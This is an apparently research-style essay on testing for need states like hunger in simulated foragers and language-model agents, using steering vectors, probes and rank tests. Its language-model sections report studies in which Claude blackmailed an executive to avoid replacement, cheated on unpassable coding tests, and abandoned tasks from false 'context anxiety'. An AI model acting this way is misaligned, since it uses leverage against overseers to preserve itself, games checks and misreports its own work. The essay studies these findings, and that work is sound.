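The number aᵢ is how much manipulation i shifts the common variable, and bⱼ is how strongly behaviour j responds to that variable. Here the shifts are 1, 2 and 1.5, and the responses are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2.

Now suppose each manipulation affected only one behavior:

| Manipulation | Approach visible food | Return to remembered patch | Cross predator's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without food | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
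| Edited gauge | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Edited activation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

No row is a multiple of another, and there is no common factor. But a popular score for such tables, the share of the summed squares that the best single factor accounts for, would still be high here, because one large entry is enough to make a table look as if it had a single cause. The squares are 0.16, 2.56 and 0.09, so a factor that reproduced only the 1.6 would account for 2.56 out of 2.81, or 91%.

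AIC does better. The rank-one model has six numbers but only five adjustable parameters, because doubling all the shifts and halving all the responses leaves every entry unchanged. Separate links need nine, so the margin is again 4. If each entry has an independent standard error of 0.1, the rank-one model has the lower AIC only when its squared misses add up to less than 8 × 0.1² = 0.08. In the second table they add up to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so AIC clearly favours separate links.

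For a behavior that occurs about half the time, a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 800 runs with the manipulation and 800 without. Filling nine cells this way, with fresh comparison runs for each, takes about 14,400 runs. Running that many would be infeasible with rats but takes little compute with a small simulated forager.

The same parameter count shows that two manipulations and two behaviors are enough for a test, even though Miller's method counts equal numbers of links with and without a shared state in that case. A two-by-two table has four entries and the rank-one model has three parameters, so any three entries predict the fourth. For the two-by-two block in the top left corner of the first table, the predicted fourth entry is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1.6. With only one behavior, there is nothing to predict, which agrees with Sober's point about single responses. Predicting entries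 before measuring them is also more convincing than fitting a finished table.

### When the pattern misleads

Two of the three rows would probably be proportional in any competent forager, even one with a separate connection for each kind of situation. If training has tuned these connections well, fasting the agent and falsifying its gauge reading will both raise all three behaviours in about the right proportions. The row for the edited activation is more informative, because it will be 0.6, 0, 0 if the vector comes from scenes with visible food and acts on a connection that only those scenes use.

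The experimenter can check this more directly by blocking the variable, that is, by lowering the gauge while holding the candidate activations at their earlier values. If the gauge affects food-seeking only through those activations, its row should fall from 0.8, 1.6, 0.4 to nearly zero. If the row falls to 0.8, 0, 0, the gauge affects the approach to visible food by another route. The forager would then have both a reflex and a need, much as the rats of Sommer and colleagues kept responding to food cues when full.

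A table can also fail to have rank one when there *is* a single variable. For example, the agent might cross the predator's area only when its hunger exceeds some threshold. A mild fast could then have effects of 0.4, 0.8 and 0, and a stronger gauge edit could have effects of 0.8, 1.6 and 0.9, which are not multiples of the first set. The experimenter can instead weaken the gauge edit until it raises the approach to visible food by 0.4, the same as the fast. If both manipulations work through one variable, they should now have equal effects on the other two behaviors as well, whatever the shape of the response. This matching test takes longer because the experimenter has to search for the right strength, but it assumes less about how each behavior depends on the variable.

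Networks allow another version of Sober's two-response test, because an experimenter can copy a hidden state. The experimenter collects hidden states from many moments when the forager's gauge is blank and its true energy is 4. The forager's own estimate of its energy will vary across these moments. The experimenter copies each state into two scenes, one with visible food and one with a remembered patch, and records whether each copy goes for the food. Suppose half of the states are hungry ones, whose copies go for the food 80% of the time in each scene, while copies of the other half do so 20% of the time. Each behavior then occurs in 50% of copies. Both would occur in 25% of pairs if the behaviors were unrelated, but with the shared state both occur in (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 34%.

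### Arousal and predicted reward

A variable that makes the forager more active would produce a perfect rank-one table, because all three behaviors involve walking somewhere. A fourth behavior can distinguish such a variable from hunger. Suppose some food moves around and reaches the forager only if the forager stands still. Hunger should then make the forager stand still more often, whereas the activity variable will make it stand still less.

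Predicted reward is harder to rule out. All three ways of making the forager hungry may also lower the reward it predicts, and a network could have learned to work harder for food whenever it predicts little reward. To separate hunger from predicted reward, the experimenter can lower predicted reward without changing the forager's energy, for example by making it thirsty. If predicted reward drives food-seeking, a thirsty forager with plenty of energy should seek food even though food won't relieve its thirst.

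The network might instead forecast the reward from eating in particular, which rises with hunger. To distinguish this forecast from a need, the experimenter can vary how nourishing the food is while keeping the energy level the same. The forecast should be higher in front of a rich patch than a poor one, whereas a need should be the same in front of both. In practice, a need probably acts partly by raising such forecasts, as in the model of salt appetite described earlier, so finding that it affects behavior through a forecast would not be evidence against the need.

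### Adding thirst to the table

To pass the specificity test, an intervention that raises "food need" must not increase drinking. The experimenter should measure drinking in scenes with water but no food, so that drinking can't fall just because the forager has walked off to eat.

The entries in the larger table below are again illustrative changes in log-odds, for an agent with a vector for each need.

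| Agent and vector | Approach food | Return to food patch | Approach water | Return to lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate needs, food vector | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate needs, water vector | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| General drive, food vector | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| General drive, water vector | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Mixture, food vector | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mixture, water vector | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

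Rank one within the food columns supports a single need for food, but rank one across the whole table means that both vectors do the same thing, which is evidence against separate needs. If the agent has separate needs, the table has rank two, with zeros where the needs don't overlap.

The mixture also has rank two. It resembles the combination that Burton and Balleine describe in animals, in which one need partly substitutes for another. Forcing such an agent into one of the other categories would be wrong. An experimenter can simply report that half of the food vector's effect carries over to water.

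The expected results depend on the reward. Under the homeostatic reward of Keramati and Gutkin, food may be less valuable to a thirsty agent, so a negative entry in the water vector's row could reflect what the agent correctly learned rather than a poor vector.

### A forager with a clock

Hunger normally continues without a visible cue, so the experimenter should also test how the agent behaves when the gauge goes blank. The best precedent for this test comes from an agent that had no hunger.

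Labash, Stelzer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent agent to forage in a 5-by-5 grid with a safe home in one corner. Day and night alternated every twenty steps. The agent gained 1 point for each piece of food and lost 2.5 for each step it spent away from home at night. It could observe whether it was day or night but not how much of the day was left. The walk home took at least four steps, so the agent had to leave the food before dark to avoid the penalty.

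It learned to do this, but it could have done so either by starting to count each time the light changed or by developing a rhythm that runs by itself, as the daily rhythms of animals do. Either method would have worked throughout training.

Labash and colleagues gave the trained agent four normal days and then left the light permanently on or permanently off. The activity of its recurrent layer kept rising and falling with a period of about 40 steps, and the agent kept leaving the food area at roughly daily intervals. A counter that starts only when the light changes would not have been triggered under these conditions. Untrained networks showed no such rhythm.

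The rhythm appeared early, after about 55 of the 37,500 training episodes. For the rest of training, it persisted under permanent day but came and went under permanent night. An experimenter who tested only one saved copy of the network, and only in the dark, might have concluded that the agent had no internal rhythm. A persistence test on a forager should therefore cover several saved copies and more than one constant gauge reading.

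Labash and colleagues also simulated jet lag by making the second day or the second night 10 steps longer than usual. This had never happened in training, and they did not retrain the network. On day 3 the agent left the food too early. It adjusted over days 4 and 5, and by day 6 its behaviour matched the light cycle again, so the light corrected the agent's rhythm but did not generate it.

Further tests flipped the light for a single step at different times of day and measured how far this shifted the rhythm. Two separately trained networks responded differently. In one, light in the early morning moved the rhythm forward and darkness moved it back, while in the evening these effects were reversed. The other reacted mainly to missing light around the morning. Two agents can therefore keep the same time by different means, and two agents that eat on time may also do so by different means.

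For the example forager, the equivalent of permanent light is a gauge that goes blank or freezes, and these are different tests. A blank gauge gives no information, so a forager that still eats at suitable times must be relying on memory. A gauge frozen at 7 gives false information, and a forager that stops eating may have a good memory but rely more on the gauge.

A clock would also pass the blank-gauge test, but hunger, unlike a daily rhythm, should depend on what the forager has eaten. Suppose the forager loses one unit of energy every 10 steps and usually sets off for food at an energy of 3, and the gauge goes blank when its energy is 6. Without a meal, it should set off after 30 steps. If the experimenter feeds it at step 10 and brings its energy to 8, it should set off 50 steps after the meal, at step 60. A clock started by the blank gauge would send it off at step 30 in both cases.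 If the meal brings its energy only to 6, it should set off 30 steps after the meal. A forager that only timed the interval since its last meal would also fail, because it would wait equally long after either meal.

To create the equivalent of jet lag, the experimenter brings the gauge back with a reading that is 2 too low. Food-seeking may jump to the new level at once or adjust over several readings. Both responses are compatible with a need, and which one occurs shows how the forager weighs the gauge against its memory. As with the thirst neurons described earlier, a forager that loses its hunger when the gauge goes blank may still have had a need while the gauge was visible.

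### Degrees of hunger

A hunger vector should have a stronger effect at a higher strength, but the effect need not increase smoothly. In ForageWorld, the reward changes only when a level crosses 5, so an agent could reasonably become hungry all at once. A better test compares the vector's effects at different strengths with the agent's own behaviour at different energy levels.

Suppose the experimenter computes a vector by subtracting a forager's activations at an energy of 6 from its activations at an energy of 4. Adding this vector to a forager with an energy of 6 should make it behave like one with an energy of 4 in every scene. Adding it at half strength should produce behavior close to that at an energy of 5. If a forager with an energy of 4 returns to a remembered patch in 60% of runs but the steered forager does so in 95%, the vector probably contains something besides hunger, even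 though steering changed the return rate in the expected direction.

### What the forager will risk

Miller's quinine measure depends on what a thirsty rat will put up with. For the forager, the corresponding cost is the chance of being caught by the predator. Let h be the pull of food and r the chance of being caught, and suppose that

log-odds of crossing = h − 20r

With h = 1, the forager crosses half the time when the risk is 5%. If a vector raises h to 2, this break-even risk rises to 10% for the same meal.

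But a vector that made the forager less afraid could have the same effect. If h stays at 1 and the 20 falls to 10, the break-even risk is also 10%. Removing the predator would distinguish the two. Greater hunger would then raise the log-odds from 1 to 2, so the forager would go for the food in 88% of runs instead of 73%. Reduced fear would leave the figure at 73%.

The experimenter should also test the forager with water, or nothing, on the far side of the predator's area. If it crosses more often in those cases too, it is probably ignoring the predator. Reading the extra crossings as hunger would be like taking the cheese vector for a loss of appetite, when it may have stopped the agent from detecting the cheese. A long detour with no danger gives a further check, because a vector that dulls fear should not make the forager walk further.

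### Combinations missing from training

In the design described earlier, the forager never encounters food behind a door at low energy during training, though it encounters every pair of these three elements. The log-odds model gives a numerical prediction for the held-out combination.

Suppose the forager gets food from behind a wall in 20% of runs at high energy and 60% at low energy. Its odds of success rise from 1/4 to 3/2, a factor of 6. Behind a door at high energy, it gets the food in 10% of runs, so its odds are 1/9. If hunger has the same effect with a door as with a wall, these odds should also rise sixfold at low energy, to 6/9, a probability of 40%. A network with a separate rule for each trained combination may still succeed in only about 10% of low-energy runs with a door.

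The prediction assumes that the forager is equally sensitive to hunger in both situations, so a result of 30% or 50% would be only weak evidence against a common variable. A result near 10% would be strong evidence against one, unless the forager can't open doors reliably. Testing it with food behind a door at high energy and with water behind a door at low energy would check whether it can.

One success could be luck, or the network may treat doors as a kind of wall, so the experimenter can train several foragers, leaving out a different combination each time. The chimpanzee debate gives a reason to expect a common variable to do well in these tests. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* criticizes Sober but applies the same statistical criteria to the animals' own models of behavior, and finds that models positing mental states have an adaptive advantage.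 For a forager, one variable that works everywhere may similarly be more useful than a long list of rules when the surroundings change.

The forager should face its new combination both with real hunger and with the hunger vector. If it goes through the door with real hunger but not with the vector, the vector has captured only part of what drives the forager.

### Reading the results

| Result | Reading it supports |
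|---|---|
| The vector works only in the scenes used to find it | A link between particular cues and actions |
| All food-seeking rises in proportion, and so does drinking with no food present | A general drive, or greater activity |
| Thirst at a fixed energy level raises food-seeking | Poor reward forecasts drive the behavior, or the needs overlap |
| Food-seeking rises in proportion, drinking does not, and blocking the variable removes the gauge's effect | A need state for food |
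| The same, but only while the gauge is visible | A need state that depends on the gauge |
| With the gauge blank, food-seeking returns at the same time whatever the forager has eaten | A clock |
| The forager crosses the predator's area more often even with nothing beyond it | Less response to danger |
| Visible food and remembered patches respond to different vectors | Two variables, each with its own range of contexts |
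| Real hunger works in new combinations but the vector does not | A need is possible, but the vector misses part of it |
| The gauge changes behavior but no vector does | No conclusion about a need, since the vectors may have missed the variable |

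## Applying the tests to language-model agents

The example forager has only encountered its own hunger, so a vector that makes it seek food in every scene probably represents that hunger. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict human writing before it acts in any game. That writing includes many descriptions of hungry people, and to predict those descriptions well, the model must anticipate what a hungry character will do next. A direction for hunger in the model may therefore encode a concept that applies to anyone, including a character in a story, a user or the agent itself.

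Suppose a language model plays the forager. Each turn, the environment sends it a line of text such as "food to the north, energy 3", and the model replies with a move. A hunger vector may move the forager toward food by making the model predict what a hungry character would do. The model could still have a need, because a concept of hunger could function as hunger if the agent's own energy controlled it. To check whether it does, the experimenter can add a starving fox to the text while the forager is full. A representation of the forager's need should track the forager's energy when the model is choosing the forager's moves, while a general concept of hunger may rise as much for the fox as it would for the forager.

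Memory also works differently in language models. Most are transformers, like the Minecraft agent, so they can attend to the activations they computed for earlier *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If the environment printed "energy 3" ten turns ago, the model can still attend to that line. Hiding the gauge therefore requires deleting the old readings too, and a fair observation baseline needs the whole transcript.

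The effect of editing activations at one token can persist in two ways. Later tokens may attend to the edited activations, or the model may have generated text under the edit, such as "I'm starving", that affects its later output. The experimenter can separate these by keeping the text and recomputing all the activations without the edit, in which case any remaining effect must come from the text.

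### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for vectors of this kind in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They presume that language models also represent hunger and fatigue, but they studied emotions because Claude expresses emotions far more often than those states when acting as an assistant.

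They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude write short stories in which a character feels each one. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, that made 1,200 stories per emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion was

v = (average over stories about that emotion) − (average over all the emotions)

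Some vectors also responded to features of the text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half the variation there, and removed those directions from every vector. The main findings were similar without this step.

In one test, the prompts differed only in how much Tylenol, a painkiller, the user said they had taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" increased and the reading for "calm" fell. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking the drug and wants more. Early layers responded similarly to 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the larger dose raised the reading for "terrified". The user expressed no terror, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood.

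These tests concern what raises a reading. To test what the vectors do, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model with the vectors while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

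Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well that vector's original readings had predicted preference. This comparison is a better control than random vectors because all 35 edits had the same strength, yet their effects differed as predicted. It is weaker evidence that the 35 emotions have separate effects, because the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions were. Much of the correlation could therefore come from one pleasantness direction that the vectors share to varying degrees.

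It is also unclear whether steering changed what Claude wanted or how it interpreted the options. The steering applied only to the words describing an activity, so the "hostile" vector may have made the activity itself seem nastier. The cheese vector in the maze raised a similar doubt. Steering on neutral text before the two options would be closer to changing a need, because it would leave the descriptions unchanged.

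### Desperation and misbehavior

In another experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across scenarios like this one. The released version rarely does so. Steering with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, while steering with "calm" made it less common. In their critique of the study, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) put the rate at 72% with more "desperate" and less "calm", and 0% with the opposite steering.

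The same vectors also affected Claude's programming. When Claude faced tests that no honest solution could pass, the reading on the "desperate" vector rose after each failure and fell once Claude passed them with a trick. Steering the model toward "desperate" made it cheat this way more often, sometimes without any emotional language in its written reasoning.

The same vector produced blackmail in one setting and cheating in another, which is good evidence that its effect generalizes. This result fits a need less well, because a need should direct the agent toward a particular outcome. Desperation may instead have made Claude less restrained in pursuing whatever goal it already had, like a forager that crosses the predator's area because it has stopped responding to danger. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which supports this reading. To separate these explanations,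 the experimenter could add an honest but much more laborious way to pass the tests. Greater motivation to pass should make the model choose this option more often, whereas reduced restraint need not.

Stronger steering sometimes changed the behavior instead of increasing it. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths Claude revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Counting only blackmail would therefore make the effect of strong steering look weak.

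### No lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors mostly encoded whichever emotion was relevant to the current text. They found no vectors among these that encoded a lasting emotional state of the assistant. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own situation when the story ends, as one would expect of a concept that applies to anyone.

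Earlier context still affected the readings on later text. Two prompts contained the same sentence about an anniversary party, but one first said that the user's marriage had lately been going badly, and the other that it had been going well. The "happy" readings in the late layers differed throughout the shared sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model can keep track of a character's emotions by attending to earlier tokens.

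Goldenberg and Gross argue that this is not enough. In their view, emotions both interpret a situation and reorganize how the whole system responds to it, and Claude's vectors show little of this reorganization. In people, for example, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what the word means.

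The second objection isn't convincing as a general test, because the hunger neurons of mice are a consistent signature and clearly don't just encode the meaning of a word. The first is stronger, but Goldenberg and Gross support it partly by noting that the network's computation has a fixed structure. Within that structure, attention weights still depend on the activations, so a vector could change which parts of the text the model uses. An experimenter could test this by steering with "afraid" and measuring whether attention shifts toward threats. Thirst in mice persists because the lack of water continues, and an unsolved task that stays in the transcript could sustain desperation in a similar way.

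### Preferences between tasks

An emotion vector may show which feeling suits a task without showing how much the model favors the task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) looked for the second kind of information in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model repeatedly chose one of two tasks and began it. From choices among 10,000 tasks, the study gave each task a score μ such that

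P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A linear probe then predicted the scores from the model's activations on each task alone, with a correlation of 0.86.

That result could be purely *descriptive*, since Gemma likes mathematics and a probe that only detected mathematics would do well. An *evaluative* direction should encode how much the model favors a task, whatever the task is. When the probe was tested on a topic left out of its training, the correlation was still 0.82. The observation baseline, a probe on text embeddings from a separate small model, reached only 0.35. Gemma before its training as an assistant gave 0.63, so much of the signal predates that training.

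The more demanding test changed Gemma's preferences but kept the tasks the same. Instructions placed before the conversation told Gemma, for example, that it hated cheese or adored cats. Its choices changed, and the probe's readings on the tasks concerned changed with them (r = 0.95) without retraining. When the instructions made Gemma like the topic of a math problem about cheese but dislike math, or the reverse, the correlation was about 0.87, whereas a probe that only recognized mathematics would have failed.

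When Gemma played different characters, the probe predicted the preferences of a practical Midwesterner (0.74) and an aesthete (0.73), but did poorly on a villain (0.38) and failed on a sadist who preferred harmful requests (−0.16). If the direction encoded what the current character wants, the probe should have predicted the sadist's preferences as well as the others'. It may partly encode how acceptable a task is to the ordinary assistant. But a probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's preferences at 0.68, so the characters share some of the representation.

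Steering had a modest effect. For 300 pairs of tasks in which Gemma's choice was not already settled, the study added the probe's direction while the model processed one task and subtracted it while the model processed the other. This changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while random directions had almost no effect. Stronger edits soon made the model incoherent.

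These preferences came from instructions, like the needs that Shuvaev and colleagues supplied as an input. No resource ran out, and nothing the model did could satisfy the preferences. The corresponding test for the forager would lower its energy without changing the instructions, then check whether the probe's reading rises for "eat the berries" but not for "drink from the lake".

### Maps, keys and failed logins

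A language-model forager would also need to track where things are and what has happened. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the tracking of locations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved toward a goal through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received the whole grid as text, so its position was never hidden.

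The probes took the model's activations and the coordinates of a square and predicted what was on that square. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time and a linear one about 39%. The 39% figure is uncertain because the paper's text gives it as an average, but its chart shows 39% only for the largest grids and 20% to 32% for the others. The nonlinear probe usually placed the agent and the goal within a square or two of their true positions, but it also marked many neighboring squares.

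Arghal and colleagues infer that the map is encoded nonlinearly. The comparison can't establish this, because of how the linear probe received its input. Its score for "the agent is here" is

w·h + ax + by + c

where h is the list of activations and x and y are the coordinates. A change in h adds the same amount to the score of every square, so the probe can't single out the agent's square however plainly the activations encode it. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

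The decoded map also explained some mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, the share that would have been right on the decoded grid ranged from 88% in fairly open grids to 37% in the most maze-like. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the share of squares decoded correctly fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. An experimenter who probes for energy only immediately before the agent acts might therefore miss it. Arghal and colleagues did not alter the activations, so it is still unknown whether the agent uses the map.

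Arghal and colleagues also found behavior that could be mistaken for a need. They put a key in some grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text that players collect keys. A language-model forager might likewise eat because characters in games do. A useful control is a world whose rules state that food does nothing. If an agent still seeks food there, and does so no more often when its energy is low than when it is high, it is following a convention.

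Tracking events is harder for a model than describing a grid in its input. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, processed about 4,000 invented records of login sessions. Three failed attempts locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the count of failures. The text never stated whether the account was locked, and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two.

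A linear probe identified the current state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a baseline that used only the words in the record. Some records contained the same events in different orders and ended in different states. On these records, the probe reached 80.8%, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%. The model's activations therefore carried information about the order of events.

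The activations did not seem to encode the number of failures. When only counting could distinguish two failures from a lock-out, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. Stating the rule at the start raised this only to 56%. As uneventful turns passed after a second failure, the probe became more likely to classify the account as locked. Its accuracy in identifying two failures fell from 82% right after the second failure to 10% after five to eight uneventful turns.

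These errors could mean that the model encoded a wrong count, or that it encoded no count and the probe's output was arbitrary. To find out, the experimenter trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had encoded a wrong count, both probes should have given the same wrong answer. They agreed in only 34% of the cases the original probe got wrong, so it is more likely that the model encoded no count. The same check would work for a probe that outputs 6 when the forager's energy is 4.

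A missing count is less serious in a transformer than in a recurrent network. The model only read these records. If it had needed to try a password, it could have attended to the earlier failures and counted them then. Similarly, probes that can't find the forager's energy level while it is walking might find it when the forager has to choose between food and water. Larger models may also keep the count throughout.

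### Budgets read and altered inside the model

Language models have resources that run out, including the number of tokens they can process or write. The most detailed work on the inside of a model concerns a more modest resource, the space left on a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so its input doesn't directly show how much space is left.

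It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and infers the width of the text from earlier lines. It then compares the two to estimate how many characters remain, and breaks the line if the next word won't fit. A linear probe could read the number of characters used so far with an R² of 0.985. To test whether the model used this count, the researchers replaced the average activations for the true count with those for another count, c:

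h̃ = h − μ(true count) + μ(c)

This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the directions that represent the count seriously impaired only its prediction of line breaks.

The model clearly uses the count. The count's only known effect so far is a single action, which is closer to a reflex than to a need, although the calculation behind it is elaborate. One could check whether a model short of space also chooses a shorter word, which would be a second response to the same shortage.

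The shape of this code also affects steering, because the counts lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions. As a simplified example, suppose three energy levels have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which lie on a half-circle. The vector from the first level to the second is (−1, 1). Adding it to the second gives (−1, 2), not the third level's (−1, 0). A steering vector that works at one energy level could therefore fail at another. Replacing the activations with the average for the desired level avoids this problem.

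Researchers have also measured and altered a model's progress through its own reasoning. *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) studied two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering. A linear probe on the last layer predicted how far through the reasoning each token was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made the reasoning shorter. With a limit of 512 tokens, the larger model's correct answers on a set of math problems rose from 36 to 100. With a limit of 2,048, they rose only from 278 to 284, and telling the model to be concise gave 316 correct answers.

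Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the model uses this direction to control its reasoning. But they edited the last layer, after all the attention steps, where almost any change directly affects the next word. The vector may simply make words such as "wait" less likely, much as the simplest vector for the forager made "eat" more likely. They mainly compared it with other ways of shortening the reasoning, not with random vectors. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered along a direction related to finishing and found that moderate strengths lengthened or shortened the reasoning fairly smoothly. At high strengths, the model repeated itself, which lengthened its output without further progress.

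Probe readings may partly reflect the token's position. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided reasoning into ten equal stages. Their best probes identified the correct stage 30% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 10% for guessing. On reasoning much longer than the training examples, accuracy was only 13% to 25%. They warn that a probe could identify the stage from the token's position and the usual length of a solution.

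Even perfectly decoding a model's progress would not be enough to determine its need, which depends on both the supply and the remaining work. A model with 2,000 tokens left has enough if the task will take another 500, but too few if it will take 5,000. The same is true of the forager that must reach a distant flag.

### Budgets studied only through behavior

For larger budgets, such as the *context window* (the amount of text a model can process at once), time and money, the evidence comes from behavior. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having built-in awareness of how many tokens it has available. According to Fortune (2025), the AI company Cognition found that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to judge that it was running out of room, even with plenty left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. People now call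 this behavior "context anxiety".

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles that fitted within their token limits. The solution to this puzzle doubles in length with each added disk. Other models were used to detect runs whose reasoning included complaints of too little room. In those runs, the models overestimated the tokens required by 24%, while in the rest they underestimated them by 19%. Runs with complaints were also less accurate. Training on successful reasoning without complaints reduced the complaints by more than half. The models gave their estimates after finishing, so the estimates may have been explanations for giving up rather than the cause.

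Other tests found the opposite error. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five models at each step of a task and asked how much more of the budget they would need. The budget was measured in tokens or turns for three tasks, and in money, weeks and storage space for a simulated warehouse. On every task, every model underestimated what it would need more often than it overestimated it. In the warehouse, the models usually predicted storage better than a formula that assumed a steady rate of use, but the formula was often as good at predicting money. A correct estimate of money can therefore come from simple arithmetic on the figures in the text, just as a forager's energy can be calculated from the number of steps.

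A visible gauge makes estimation easier. *Context Language Models* (2026) found that models were poor at judging the length of long prompts, and that token counts placed in the text helped. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a live gauge of how full their context was and a command for replacing old material with a summary. They told the models to consider summarizing at 85% full, and most of the models that used the command waited until their context was about that full.

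Without that instruction, and with room for 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary when the space was 29% full, and Claude Opus 5.5 when it was 16% full. The gauge was the same in both conditions, so the instruction strongly affected how the models used it. When warned that space was nearly gone, Claude mostly finished and gave its answer, while the other three models mostly summarized and carried on. A single model that switched between these two responses depending on the situation would look more like an agent with a need for space.

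*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes the closest counterpart to the example forager. Its agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving uses two units of energy and staying put uses one. They die when their energy reaches zero, and they receive no instruction to survive. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights are not public, so outsiders could observe the agents' behavior but not edit their activations.

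Running an open-weight model in the same world would allow the full test. The experimenter would compute a hunger vector and apply it while the text shows plenty of energy. The test situations should include visible food, food that the agent has to ask another agent for, and a choice between moving and staying put to save energy. Including a second agent with a low energy reading in the same text would show whether the vector represents this agent's energy or any agent's. In a world where eating does nothing, an agent that takes the rules into account should stop looking for food, however strongly the vector is applied.
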